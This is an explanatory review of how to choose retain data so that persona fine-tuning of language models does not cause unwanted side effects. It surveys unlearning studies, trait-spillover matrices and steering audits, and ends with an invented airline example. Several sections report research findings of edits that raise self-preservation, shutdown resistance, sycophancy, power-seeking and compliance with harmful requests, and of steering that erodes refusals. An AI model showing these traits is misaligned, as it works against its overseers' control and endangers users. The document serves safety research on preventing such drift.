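Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared image classifiers after unlearning with classifiers retrained from scratch without the deleted images. When they made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9, it lost more accuracy on digits whose representations lie closer to 9. They also derived the effect in linear regression, for a method that deletes one example $x_f$ by training the model to do worse on it. Compared with retraining, the expected squared error on a retained example $x_q$ rises by approximately

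$$c\,\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$$

where $c$ is the same for every retained example. If all examples have the same length as vectors, one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted example suffers nine times as much damage as one with 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich also show that, in a simplified linear classifier, training on all the retained examples can restore the right predictions on those examples, but predictions on new inputs near the deleted ones may still be wrong. The error comes from the part of the new input that the deleted examples account for. They conclude that correcting the targets on the deleted examples is better than relying on retain data to repair the harm. When they trained a small model on retained neighbours and used its predictions as targets in place of random labels, the result was much closer to retraining. The equivalent in a persona edit would be better persona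 examples, such as warm, correct replies to distressed users.

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026) built a separate test set of retained images that resemble the forgotten ones, so that a good overall average could not hide damage to them. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) first raise the loss on the forget set while protecting only the retained examples less related to it, then use a separate step to limit the harm to closely related ones.

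These studies mainly concern classifiers. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests language models with questions in 16 tiers of increasing distance from the forgotten topic. When the topic is the Challenger disaster, the nearest tier covers other facts about the same space shuttle. Two further groups test similarity in wording rather than topic. One reuses the sentence patterns of the forgotten questions, as in "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" The other reuses their words, for example by asking about the depth of Challenger Deep.

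The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly before and after two unlearning methods. Both methods used retain data from an older dataset that was not graded in this way. NPO trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers, while PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem.

| Questions | Original model | NPO | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tier | 44.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
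| Tiers 1 to 5 | 36.0 | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| Tiers 6 to 15 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 34.0 |
| Same sentence pattern | 36.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Same words, other subject | 70.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |

After NPO, the model lost nearly two-thirds of its correct answers in the nearest tier, about a fifth in the distant tiers and almost none in general knowledge. The nearest tier seems to contain only about 25 questions, but the trend is clear. Sentence patterns also mattered. After PDU, the model lost 16 points on questions that shared only their form with the questions about the disaster. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work that found that questions with the same syntax as the forgotten ones were affected most. In its example, forgetting when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born can make the model worse at answering when Donald Trump was born.

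The absence of even a single word from the retain set can be enough to damage a model's answers. One question in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* asks which letter in "Challenger" repeats first. The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning, the model trained with NPO answered C and others produced nonsense, because "Challenger" had appeared only in the data to forget.

Training on graded retain questions, together with pattern and word questions, raised the average retain score of PDU's model from 39.5% to 46.8%. The original model scored 51.1%. NPO's model stayed at about 40%, though it forgot far more of the target. The new training data also changed the questions to forget, so the retain questions may not account for all of the improvement.

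Other text in the prompt can also bring a retained question close to the fine-tuning data. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge. After unlearning with RMU, a widely used method, Zephyr-7B scored 56.5% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the original model's 58.1%. When a question about hazardous knowledge preceded each MMLU question, the original scored 55.9% and the RMU model 29.5%. Ling and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 42.2% by steering the forgotten content towards nearby retained representations. They did not reweight the retain data, so the improvement is little evidence about how to choose it. However, a developer could easily adapt the test by placing some text from the persona examples before an unrelated retained question and checking whether the answer changes.

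### Giving close examples more weight

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, used closeness to sample retain data for a language model. They first confirmed that after unlearning, the model's answers to retain questions had changed more if the questions were closer to the forget set. They then ranked all retain examples by distance, with the closest first, and gave each the weight

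$$w = 1 + \beta \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of retain examples, $\alpha$ is the share that counts as close (with $\alpha N$ rounded up), and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The chance of drawing an example during training is proportional to its weight.

With 1,000 retain examples, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 4$ (values chosen only for illustration), the closest example has a weight of almost 5, the hundredth has a weight of 3, and every example from the two-hundredth onwards has a weight of 1. The closest fifth of the examples supplies 43% of the draws.

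The order depends on distances that the developer computes once, before training. In a sample of their data, Xu, Qu and colleagues found that training hardly changed these distances and that the ranking stayed almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998.

The method's components were added one at a time to an existing reinforcement-learning method, with the weighting last. Adding the weighting raised the score on questions about neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting barely changed. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained. The questions cover only neighbouring facts, which the weighting favours, and the comparison does not report the effect on distant facts.

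Favouring close examples leaves fewer draws for distant ones. In the illustration, a distant setting that supplied 1% of the retain set would supply only 0.7% of the draws. If the average drift is at most 0.01 nats per token, the drift in that setting could then be as high as 1.4 nats per token, up from 1.0. A developer can avoid this by fixing each setting's share of the draws first and favouring close examples only within each setting.

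### Predicting damage from the original model's activations

The studies of closeness mostly concern removing knowledge. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from fine-tuning that trains a model to imitate examples, as a persona edit does. It examines whether the model's internal response to a prompt before training predicts how badly it will answer that prompt afterwards.

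Researchers fine-tuned two 32B Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code and had judge models score their answers to test questions for alignment. They also recorded the activations each question's prompt produced before fine-tuning, and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. A simple regression on those measurements explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in later alignment scores on held-out questions. It worked with both the original chat model and the pretrained model it was made from.

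This could make a trial edit more useful. Zhang and colleagues generated 50 or 100 answers per question, which takes a lot of compute for a large pool. A developer could instead score a few hundred prompts after a trial run, fit the regression to those scores, and use it to pick out which of thousands of other candidates fine-tuning is likely to damage. But at least half of the variation would remain unexplained, and the trial run would still be necessary because the regression has to be fitted to measured damage.

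The regression may also partly predict how much a question invites a harmful answer regardless of fine-tuning. On the two larger question sets, scores after fine-tuning correlated modestly, at about 0.3, with the pretrained model's scores. Choosing retain examples requires predicting the change from the reference model, so a developer should fit the regression to the difference between the fine-tuned and reference models' scores.

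In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues tested closeness more directly by measuring how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the directions that the training prompts occupied before fine-tuning. The activations of test prompts with more overlap later moved more like those of the training prompts. This overlap explained between 73% and 84% of the variation in similarity of movement at a middle layer, but less than 30% at the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained almost nothing. The analysis shows that closeness predicts how activations move, but does not show that it predicts worse answers. All of the activation results come from one family of models and from entirely harmful training data.

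### Where the two criteria disagree

Selecting examples by loss gap would often give different results from selecting them by closeness. The table gives guesses, not measurements, for a warmth edit trained on personal conversations. Each candidate example includes the reference model's answer.

| Candidate | Closeness to the edit | Loss gap after a trial edit |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to someone grieving | High | High, but the change is wanted |
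| A birthday message for a friend | High | Low, because the answer is already warm |
| A ruthless moneylender's reply | Low | High, if the edit softens villains |
| The capital of France | Low | Low |

Selecting retain examples by closeness would include the birthday message, which needs no protection, and miss the moneylender example. Selecting them by loss gap would catch the moneylender example, provided it was in the pool.

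Emergent misalignment is the clearest case against choosing retain examples by their closeness to the training data. Training on insecure code changes a model's answers about boredom and money, but the closest retain examples would be other coding questions. Kaczér and colleagues note that their general benign data reduced misalignment more than in-domain data did in an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, although the two studies used different models. Clarke and colleagues found that benign tasks similar to the training data strengthened the link between misbehaviour and a special prompt. Removing facts about the Challenger disaster, however, did most of its damage to closely related material. Forgetting a fact seems to cause mostly local harm, but a persona edit changes the model's character, and the effects of such a change can spread widely.

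There is also a mathematical reason why the unlearning results may not carry over. One small training step on an edit example $f$ changes the loss on a retain example $q$ by about

$$\Delta \ell_q \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell_q, \nabla \ell_f \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. When two examples are close, this product tends to be large, but it can have either sign. Many unlearning methods train the model away from correct answers, so similar questions with correct answers usually suffer. A persona edit trains the model towards answers that the developer considers good. Examples that are both kind and accurate about medicine could improve the answers to neighbouring medical questions, while kind but inaccurate ones would harm them. Closeness therefore suggests where an edit will have an effect, but the developer needs answers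 from a trial edit to find out whether the effect is harmful.

No published study seems to have compared the two criteria on a persona edit. A fair comparison would draw three retain sets of equal size from one pool, one chosen by loss gap, one by closeness and one at random, and use the reference model's responses in all three. It would test the edited models in held-out settings both near the edit and far from it, since a test only near the edit would favour the set chosen by closeness.

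## Forecasting which other traits an edit will move

To decide which examples belong in the candidate pool, the developer needs to forecast which traits the edit will move. Testing the finished model would also reveal some of these changes, but the developer would then have to train again with new retain data.

Ordinary tests of the original model may not show which other traits an edit will move. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, one of whom explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed almost no sign of either behaviour. But when the researchers fine-tuned them only to explain science in the rubber-duck style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade. The researchers could prevent this by first training the model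 not to discourage friendships, but only because they had planted that behaviour and knew to look for it. A developer choosing retain data would likewise need to know which behaviours to look for.

### Raising one trait and measuring the other 23

Hunter and colleagues provide the broadest measurements for such a forecast. They raised 24 traits one at a time, including agreeableness, sycophancy, narcissism, self-preservation and compliance with harmful requests, and measured how far each of the others moved. They used four methods: a system prompt asking for the trait, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model (the version before assistant training) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers did not run every method on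 every model, so there were 240 runs in total.

For each method and model, the results form a spillover matrix, with a row for each raised trait and a column for each measured trait. Every trait has at least 100 test questions. The judge first checks whether a reply gives any evidence about the trait, then scores the reply from 0 to 100.

Raw scores would hide changes near the ends of the scale, where a model that rarely gives harmful help might move from 1 to 4. Hunter and colleagues therefore convert each score $s$ to log-odds:

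$$\ell(s) = \ln\frac{s+0.5}{100.5-s}$$

A trait's value is the average log-odds of its scores over the test questions, divided by the trait's typical spread between replies. The spillover is the edited model's value minus the original's. Suppose a trait has two test questions, on which the original model scores 20 and 50 and the edited model scores 50 and 80. The log-odds go from −1.37 and 0 to 0 and 1.37, so their average rises by 1.37. If the typical spread is 2, the spillover is 0.68.

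This conversion exaggerates small changes in scores near zero. A rise from 0 to 1 counts slightly more than a rise from 50 to 75, so a small change in the judge's score can look like a large change in behaviour. A developer should read some of the replies before collecting retain data for a trait whose score moved near zero.

In a typical run, the other 23 traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the target trait (the median ratio was 0.27), which adds up to about six times the intended change. Some of this total is noise, because the ratio measures the size of each change regardless of direction, so random variation between runs adds to it. Runs that moved the target further also tended to produce more spillover.

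### What predicts the matrix

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They scored each by its rank correlation with the measured values, which is 1 if the forecast puts every matrix entry in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column of the table converts this correlation into the chance of correctly picking the higher of two random entries, assuming roughly bell-shaped values.

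| Forecast | Rank correlation | Picks the higher of two entries |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average effect of the other edits (drift) | 0.58 | 70% |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on nothing in particular | 0.34 | 62% |
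| Correlations between traits in people | about 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 | 56% |

The best of these forecasts are good enough for a shortlist. If a developer used a system prompt to find the six traits, out of 23, that rise most, then at a correlation of 0.58 about three of them would also be among the six that fine-tuning raises most. The shortlist would miss the other three or so, but six traits picked at random would include only one or two of the right ones.

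A rank correlation also gives little information about the few largest effects, which matter most to a developer. Training models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2, while the forecast from human psychology was near zero. This drop was more than twice the effect of cooperation on harmful compliance discussed below.

The 0.71 figure may be optimistic for a pilot on an unrelated small model, because two of the three models are versions of the same Qwen model and all three trained on the same demonstrations. Claude, however, had a harder task than the other forecasters, because it could read the test questions and scoring rules but saw no results, and it had to make one forecast for all three models.

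System prompts take the least compute of the useful forecasting methods because they require no training. They also revealed the links between behaviours that Hahm and colleagues had planted through training documents. When models were prompted to show one of a character's two behaviours, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of replies, compared with none in models that had not been trained on the documents. Examples in the prompt are less dependable. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, they predicted fine-tuning spillover well on the base model (0.67) but poorly on the assistant version (0.16), where a persona edit would start.

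Forecasting from a prompt can also get the direction of a change wrong. In the warmth study, Llama-70B became more accurate on plain questions when prompted to be warm, but less accurate when fine-tuned to be warm.

### Drift that comes with almost any edit

Drift predicted spillover as well as the system prompt did, although it uses no information about the edit itself. It forecasts how an edit will move sycophancy, for example, by averaging how all the other edits moved sycophancy. Some traits evidently move under many different edits. Part of the prompt's success may come from the same pattern, since the correlations pool all the edits. It is therefore unclear how well a prompt predicts the spillover specific to one edit.

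In Qwen3.5-9B, the average edit raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Across the 24 traits, this drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between Qwen and its base model. Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of the character the model acquired in post-training. If so, a developer with access to the base model can find vulnerable traits without any training, by checking where the two models differ most.

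Fine-tuning itself seems to explain only part of the drift. The researchers also trained copies of each model on data designed to elicit no particular trait. In Qwen, this moved the same three traits in the same directions but much less. Care for the user fell by 0.34, and the other two rose by 0.15. The gap may be partly due to the choice of traits, because several edits taught unpleasant ones, such as spitefulness or narcissism, and the average includes their effects.

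The model that wrote the training responses can also affect which traits move. In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained on ordinary replies from three other models. Its traits moved strongly towards those of Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) and GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the match with Nemotron was no better than chance. Persona examples often come from another model, so some of the spillover may come from imitating that model's general character.

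Drift need not have a steady direction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Some preferences rose, some fell, and some spiked before returning to roughly their starting levels. The paper recommends comparing any trained preference with a control run of this kind, which is good advice for persona edits too.

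### Benign traits that raise harmful ones

Some side effects in the matrix would be hard to guess from the name of the trait. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users. From studies of human personality, one would expect the opposite. Training for deontological (rule-based) ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Teaching models to claim sentience had the largest effect of this kind, raising self-preservation by 1.10.

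Much of the effect of cooperation training may have little to do with cooperation, because Qwen's average drift was also large. Its drift towards harmful compliance was 0.56, two-thirds of the figure for cooperation training. Cooperation training lowered care for the user by 0.52, less than Qwen's average drift of 0.99 on that trait. The cooperation figures are averages over three models, so one can't simply subtract Qwen's drift from them. A developer would still want to prevent these changes, whatever their cause.

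Hunter and colleagues also found three clusters of traits that tend to move together. The first contains narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy, the second agreeableness and care for the user, and the third honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Testing only one trait from each cluster would save effort, but it could easily miss self-preservation, which fits none of the clusters well and is the concerning trait that benign edits raised most often.

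Another possible shortcut is to train a model towards a harmful trait and see which benign traits move with it. This would work if spillover were symmetric, meaning that training for trait A affected trait B as much as the reverse. The correlation between the two directions was 0.56 with GRPO, which is fairly symmetric, but only 0.18 with supervised fine-tuning. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged.

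Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found a similar asymmetry when they changed behaviour by adding directions to a model's activations instead of training it. They measured 67 behaviours in three models. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A measure of how similar two traits are gives the same forecast in both directions, so it can't get both effects right when their signs differ. Ong and colleagues also found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on the behaviour affected, which is consistent with drift in the fine-tuned models.

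### Forecasts from reading the training data

A developer could also have a language model read the training data and predict the effects of fine-tuning on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* on 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. They counted a failure as increased only if it rose by more than the drift they saw after benign fine-tuning. Frontier models that read 100 training examples and gave a probability did little better than chance, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking).

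A more elaborate forecaster reached 0.80 by combining a model's reading of the data with how often each failure had occurred after earlier training runs. However, it relied almost entirely on the model's rating of how strongly the data pushes towards any failure at all. That rating would help a developer spot bad data, but it would help less with well-meant persona examples, where the developer wants to know which trait will move.

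Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for cases where side effects are hard to forecast. They produced 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but induce one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and, in 63% of trials, picked a behaviour that the data induced. Guessing would have succeeded in 50% of trials, and a frontier model succeeded in 86%. Part of the model's advantage came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced.

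These datasets also test how far results from a small model carry over. Ye and colleagues found them by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% produced the same side effect in all five other models they tried. Among the datasets that every automated auditor had got wrong, only 53% did. A pilot on a small model therefore seems least reliable for the side effects that are hardest to predict. Some side effects also failed to reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again, which is a good reason to run a pilot more than once.

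### An audit of safety after preventative steering

A method meant to limit one trait can also change others. One example is preventative steering, the defence tested by Kaczér and colleagues. It pushes activations towards a trait only during fine-tuning. Earlier work recommended it because it preserves MMLU scores. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines its effect on refusals.

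They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, while steering them with the matching direction at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the safety benchmarks HarmBench and XSTest, without steering and at full strength.

| Model | Hallucination, HarmBench | Sycophancy, HarmBench | Sycophancy, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
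| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 8.5 → about 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 20 → 14 | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 48 → 48 | 42 → 59 |

Within each series of runs, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. Hallucination remained at 70% or more in every model, so steering against it changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. A developer who measured only capability and the target trait would have missed the change in refusals, which was the main effect.

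In this case, the main effect was an improvement. Without steering, 61% of HarmBench attacks succeeded on Llama fine-tuned on hallucination data, compared with 8% on Llama fine-tuned on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data eroded refusals and steering largely counteracted the damage. But they measured attack success only on fine-tuned models, so the audit doesn't show how close steering brought those models to the originals.

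Steering for sycophancy affected HarmBench and XSTest results differently. On Llama, it made HarmBench attacks slightly more successful but reduced unsafe compliance on XSTest. Qwen2.5-14B looked unchanged on HarmBench but showed a 17-point rise on XSTest. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences like Llama's may be noise, but the 17-point rise is less likely to be. A spillover matrix with a single column for refusal could miss such differences between benchmarks, so a forecast should include at least two safety tests.

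### A pilot before the real edit

These findings suggest a procedure for choosing retain data, but Hunter and colleagues did not test it, and their experiments included no retain set.

1. Write down the intended change and the traits that should stay as they are. Measure all of them in the reference model.
2. Ask the reference model for the new persona in a system prompt, using several wordings, and measure what else moves.
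3. Fine-tune a small model on the actual persona examples, two or three times. Fine-tune another copy on neutral data of the same size and from the same source, then repeat the measurements on both.
4. Add retain prompts for the traits that moved but should not have, with responses from the reference model.
5. Train the real edit and test it on fresh prompts, including prompts for traits that did not move in the pilot.

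If the real edit will use reinforcement learning, the small model should too, since GRPO and supervised fine-tuning had rather different side effects.

The table gives invented results for an edit that makes an assistant sound more confident.

| Trait | System prompt | Small model, persona data | Small model, neutral data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −1.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 | Add retain data |
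| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Add retain data |
| Narcissism | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | Test again after the edit |
| Care for animals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Test again after the edit |

In the second row, harmful compliance rises equally in the persona and neutral runs, so the persona is not the cause. The trait still needs protection, because users of the edited model would get more harmful help whatever the cause. Since drift affects many edits in similar ways, a developer who regularly edits personas could keep a standard set of retain data for the usual traits and add only what each new edit requires.

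A retain prompt for a trait needs to give that trait a chance to appear. The answer to a question about the boiling point of water reveals little about agreeableness. The developer could filter prompts using the judge's first check in Hunter and colleagues' evaluation, keeping only those where the reference model's reply provides evidence about the trait. The developer can then select examples by loss gap, as in the previous section.

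If the judge inevitably rates confident replies as less agreeable, retaining agreeable but hesitant replies will work against the edit. In that case, persona examples that are both confident and considerate would help more.

The forecasts have other weaknesses. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once, and one judge model supplied all the scores. A second judge agreed closely with it on a sample (a correlation of 0.92), but people made only spot checks. Fine-tuning used just 50 examples per trait, or about seven weight updates for the Qwen models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 3,667 responses, and the matrix doesn't show how spillover would develop over training that long.

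The fine-tuning matrices for the two assistant models also have no rows for agreeableness or care for the user, the traits closest to warmth. Supervised fine-tuning failed to raise either trait in either model, perhaps because both models already scored highly, and the researchers excluded those runs. System prompts did raise both traits, so the prompt results are the best available guide for a warmth edit.

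Finally, the matrix forecasts which traits will change, but not how the changes will vary by setting. Its tests use replies of at most 512 tokens, so a measured fall in care for the user could be worse late in a long conversation, or absent when the model is using tools. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including coding, creative writing and emotional support, but pooled them in their main results. A developer could run the pilot's tests separately in each setting that matters, though this would require generating and judging many more replies.

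## A worked retain set for one persona edit

This invented example shows how a developer could combine these findings. An airline's customer-service model gives correct but curt answers, and the airline wants to make it warmer. The model works in English, Spanish, Hindi and Polish, looks up and changes bookings with tools, and helps train staff by playing difficult passengers. Nobody has tested this retain set design, and every figure below without a named source is made up.

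### Sorting the behaviours

The developer starts by sorting the model's behaviours into three lists.

| Should change | Must stay the same | Hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the problem before giving the procedure | Fares, refund rules and deadlines | Length of replies |
| Kinder wording when it refuses | Which requests it refuses | Apologies |
| A word of comfort for upset passengers | Tool calls, and asking before it cancels anything | Vouchers given as goodwill |
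| | Polite forms of address in Hindi and Polish | Handing passengers over to a person |
| | The rudeness of the passengers it plays | |

The developer has to make decisions about the third list before training. The airline lets the model offer vouchers of up to €50. A warmer model might offer more of them, but this generosity is hard to distinguish from giving in to pressure, so the developer decides to keep the voucher rate unchanged. The developer allows more apologies for the inconvenience, but not more apologies that admit fault, and also accepts slightly longer replies and more handovers of distressed passengers.

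These lists also determine which responses go into the retain set. When the model plays a rude passenger, nothing should change, so the developer keeps the reference model's whole reply. When the model changes a booking, the developer applies the KL penalty only to the tokens of the tool call, so that the message to the passenger can become warmer. In ordinary chat with passengers, the reference model's replies have the right facts in the wrong tone, so staff write new replies that are warm and correct. Strictly speaking, these new replies are persona examples rather than retain data.

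### Eight settings out of 64

The developer expects five factors to matter: language, whether the model has tools, whether the context is short or long, whether the conversation is ordinary or roleplay, and whether the user is neutral or distressed. Four languages and four factors with two levels each give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. Collecting good data for all of them would be expensive, so the developer starts with eight.

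| | Language | Task | Context | Mode | User | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Chat | Short | Ordinary | Neutral | A question about cabin bags |
| 2 | English | Tools | Long | Roleplay | Distressed | A tearful trainee rehearses a rebooking on a practice system |
| 3 | Spanish | Chat | Short | Roleplay | Distressed | A shaken trainee asks to replay a bad call |
| 4 | Spanish | Tools | Long | Ordinary | Neutral | Changes to six group bookings |
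| 5 | Hindi | Chat | Long | Ordinary | Distressed | A stranded passenger, many messages in |
| 6 | Hindi | Tools | Short | Roleplay | Neutral | A trainee practises one seat change |
| 7 | Polish | Chat | Long | Roleplay | Neutral | A full rehearsal of a complaint |
| 8 | Polish | Tools | Short | Ordinary | Distressed | A cancellation after a death in the family |

This is an orthogonal array of strength 2, which means for any two columns, every pair of levels appears equally often. Each language appears once with each level of every other factor, such as once with tools and once without. Pairs that don't involve language, such as tools with a distressed user, each appear twice. Eight rows is the minimum because four languages and two kinds of task already make eight pairs.

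Engineers use pairwise arrays to test software with many options, and *Imperative Interference* (2026) used them to study how 22 blocks of a system prompt interact. The approach assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors at once (*TestifAI*, 2026).

The eight rows contain every three-way combination of the four two-level factors, but only 48 of the 96 ways to combine a language with levels of two other factors. For example, the only distressed English speaker in the table is in a long roleplay with tools. The table has no sad English speaker asking a plain question in a short chat, though most of the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study lost the most accuracy with this kind of user. A developer who already expects trouble in a missing combination, perhaps because of a pilot run, should add it as a ninth row.

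Hindi, tools and distress never occur together either. The edited model could handle routine booking changes in Hindi correctly, and comfort upset Hindi speakers in chat without getting the facts wrong, but still cancel a booking without asking when an upset Hindi speaker wants it done at once. None of the eight rows would directly penalize that. To include every three-way combination, the developer would need 20 rows, because each language needs five rows to cover every pair of levels of the other four factors.

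*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much pairwise testing can miss, though for models that answer questions about pictures. Wan and Wang altered the pictures, for example by blurring them, and the questions, for example by adding typing errors, then tried 400 combinations of a picture change and a question change. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions. Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. When they instead ordered the tests by where other models had failed, 25 tests found about 80%.

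The comparison suggests that a record of past failures is more useful than a neutral design, although changes to personas may not interact the way blur and typing errors do. An airline without such a record can start with the array and add rows as it finds failures.

### How much weight each setting gets

The table lists the settings to sample but not how heavily to weight them. Weighting them by expected use produces the best average for passengers as a whole, but it can hide a setting where the model does badly. Suppose two candidate models make errors that the reference model would not have made, at the following rates.

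| Setting | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. English, chat | 70% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2. English, tools, roleplay | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 3. Spanish, chat, roleplay | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 4. Spanish, tools | 18% | 1% | 2% |
| 5. Hindi, chat, distressed | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| 6. Hindi, tools, roleplay | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 7. Polish, chat, roleplay | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 8. Polish, tools, distressed | 2% | 30% | 5% |
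| **Average by use** | | **1.4%** | **1.8%** |
| **Equal average** | | **5.7%** | **3.1%** |
| **Worst setting** | | **30%** | **5%** |

Model A has the better average when weighted by use, with about 137 errors in 10,000 conversations compared with about 182 for model B. But 60 of model A's errors affect the 200 distressed Polish speakers who need a booking changed, while model B makes 10 errors in that group. Model B is the better choice here because a wrongly cancelled flight does more harm than a wrong baggage allowance, and because with model A this small group of passengers would suffer most of the harm. If every error did equal harm, model A would arguably be better.

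The weights matter during training too. If setting 8 gets 2% of the weight in a KL penalty, its drift can reach 50 times the permitted average, compared with 8 times under equal weights. A developer can go further and train on whichever setting is currently worst. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the retain loss in setting $i$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_i L_i(\theta)\Big]$$

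The maximum comes from distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) credit the general approach to Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013), among others, and the version with predefined groups to Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019). If the set contains every mixture of the groups, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective needs only a maximum over settings.

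Sagawa and colleagues compared the three kinds of weighting on image and language tasks. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. In their first experiment, ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group. Each entry in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, from a later comparison with better-tuned models.

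| Task | Groups as they occur | Equal groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair colour in portraits | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Equal weighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but none on the language task, where Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasized the rare group. The worst-group objective had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three tasks, but it lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

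It also requires a group label for every training example, so it can't be applied to a setting the developer hasn't thought of. It needs strong regularization too, such as a heavy penalty on large weights or an early end to training. With standard regularization, the worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 41.1% with either objective, because both models fitted the training data almost perfectly and the worst group had hardly any training loss left to reduce. Similarly, if a retain set has 50 prompts for a rare setting, the model may match the reference model on those 50 and still drift on new ones, so the developer should choose the weights using fresh prompts.

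In a persona edit, the worst-group objective has the same weakness as ranking by loss gap, because a large drift may be the intended change. If $L_i$ measured drift over whole replies, replies to distressed passengers would probably get most of the weight, and training would pull them back towards the old curt tone. It would be safer to measure the error rate in each setting periodically during training and give more weight to the settings where it is high.

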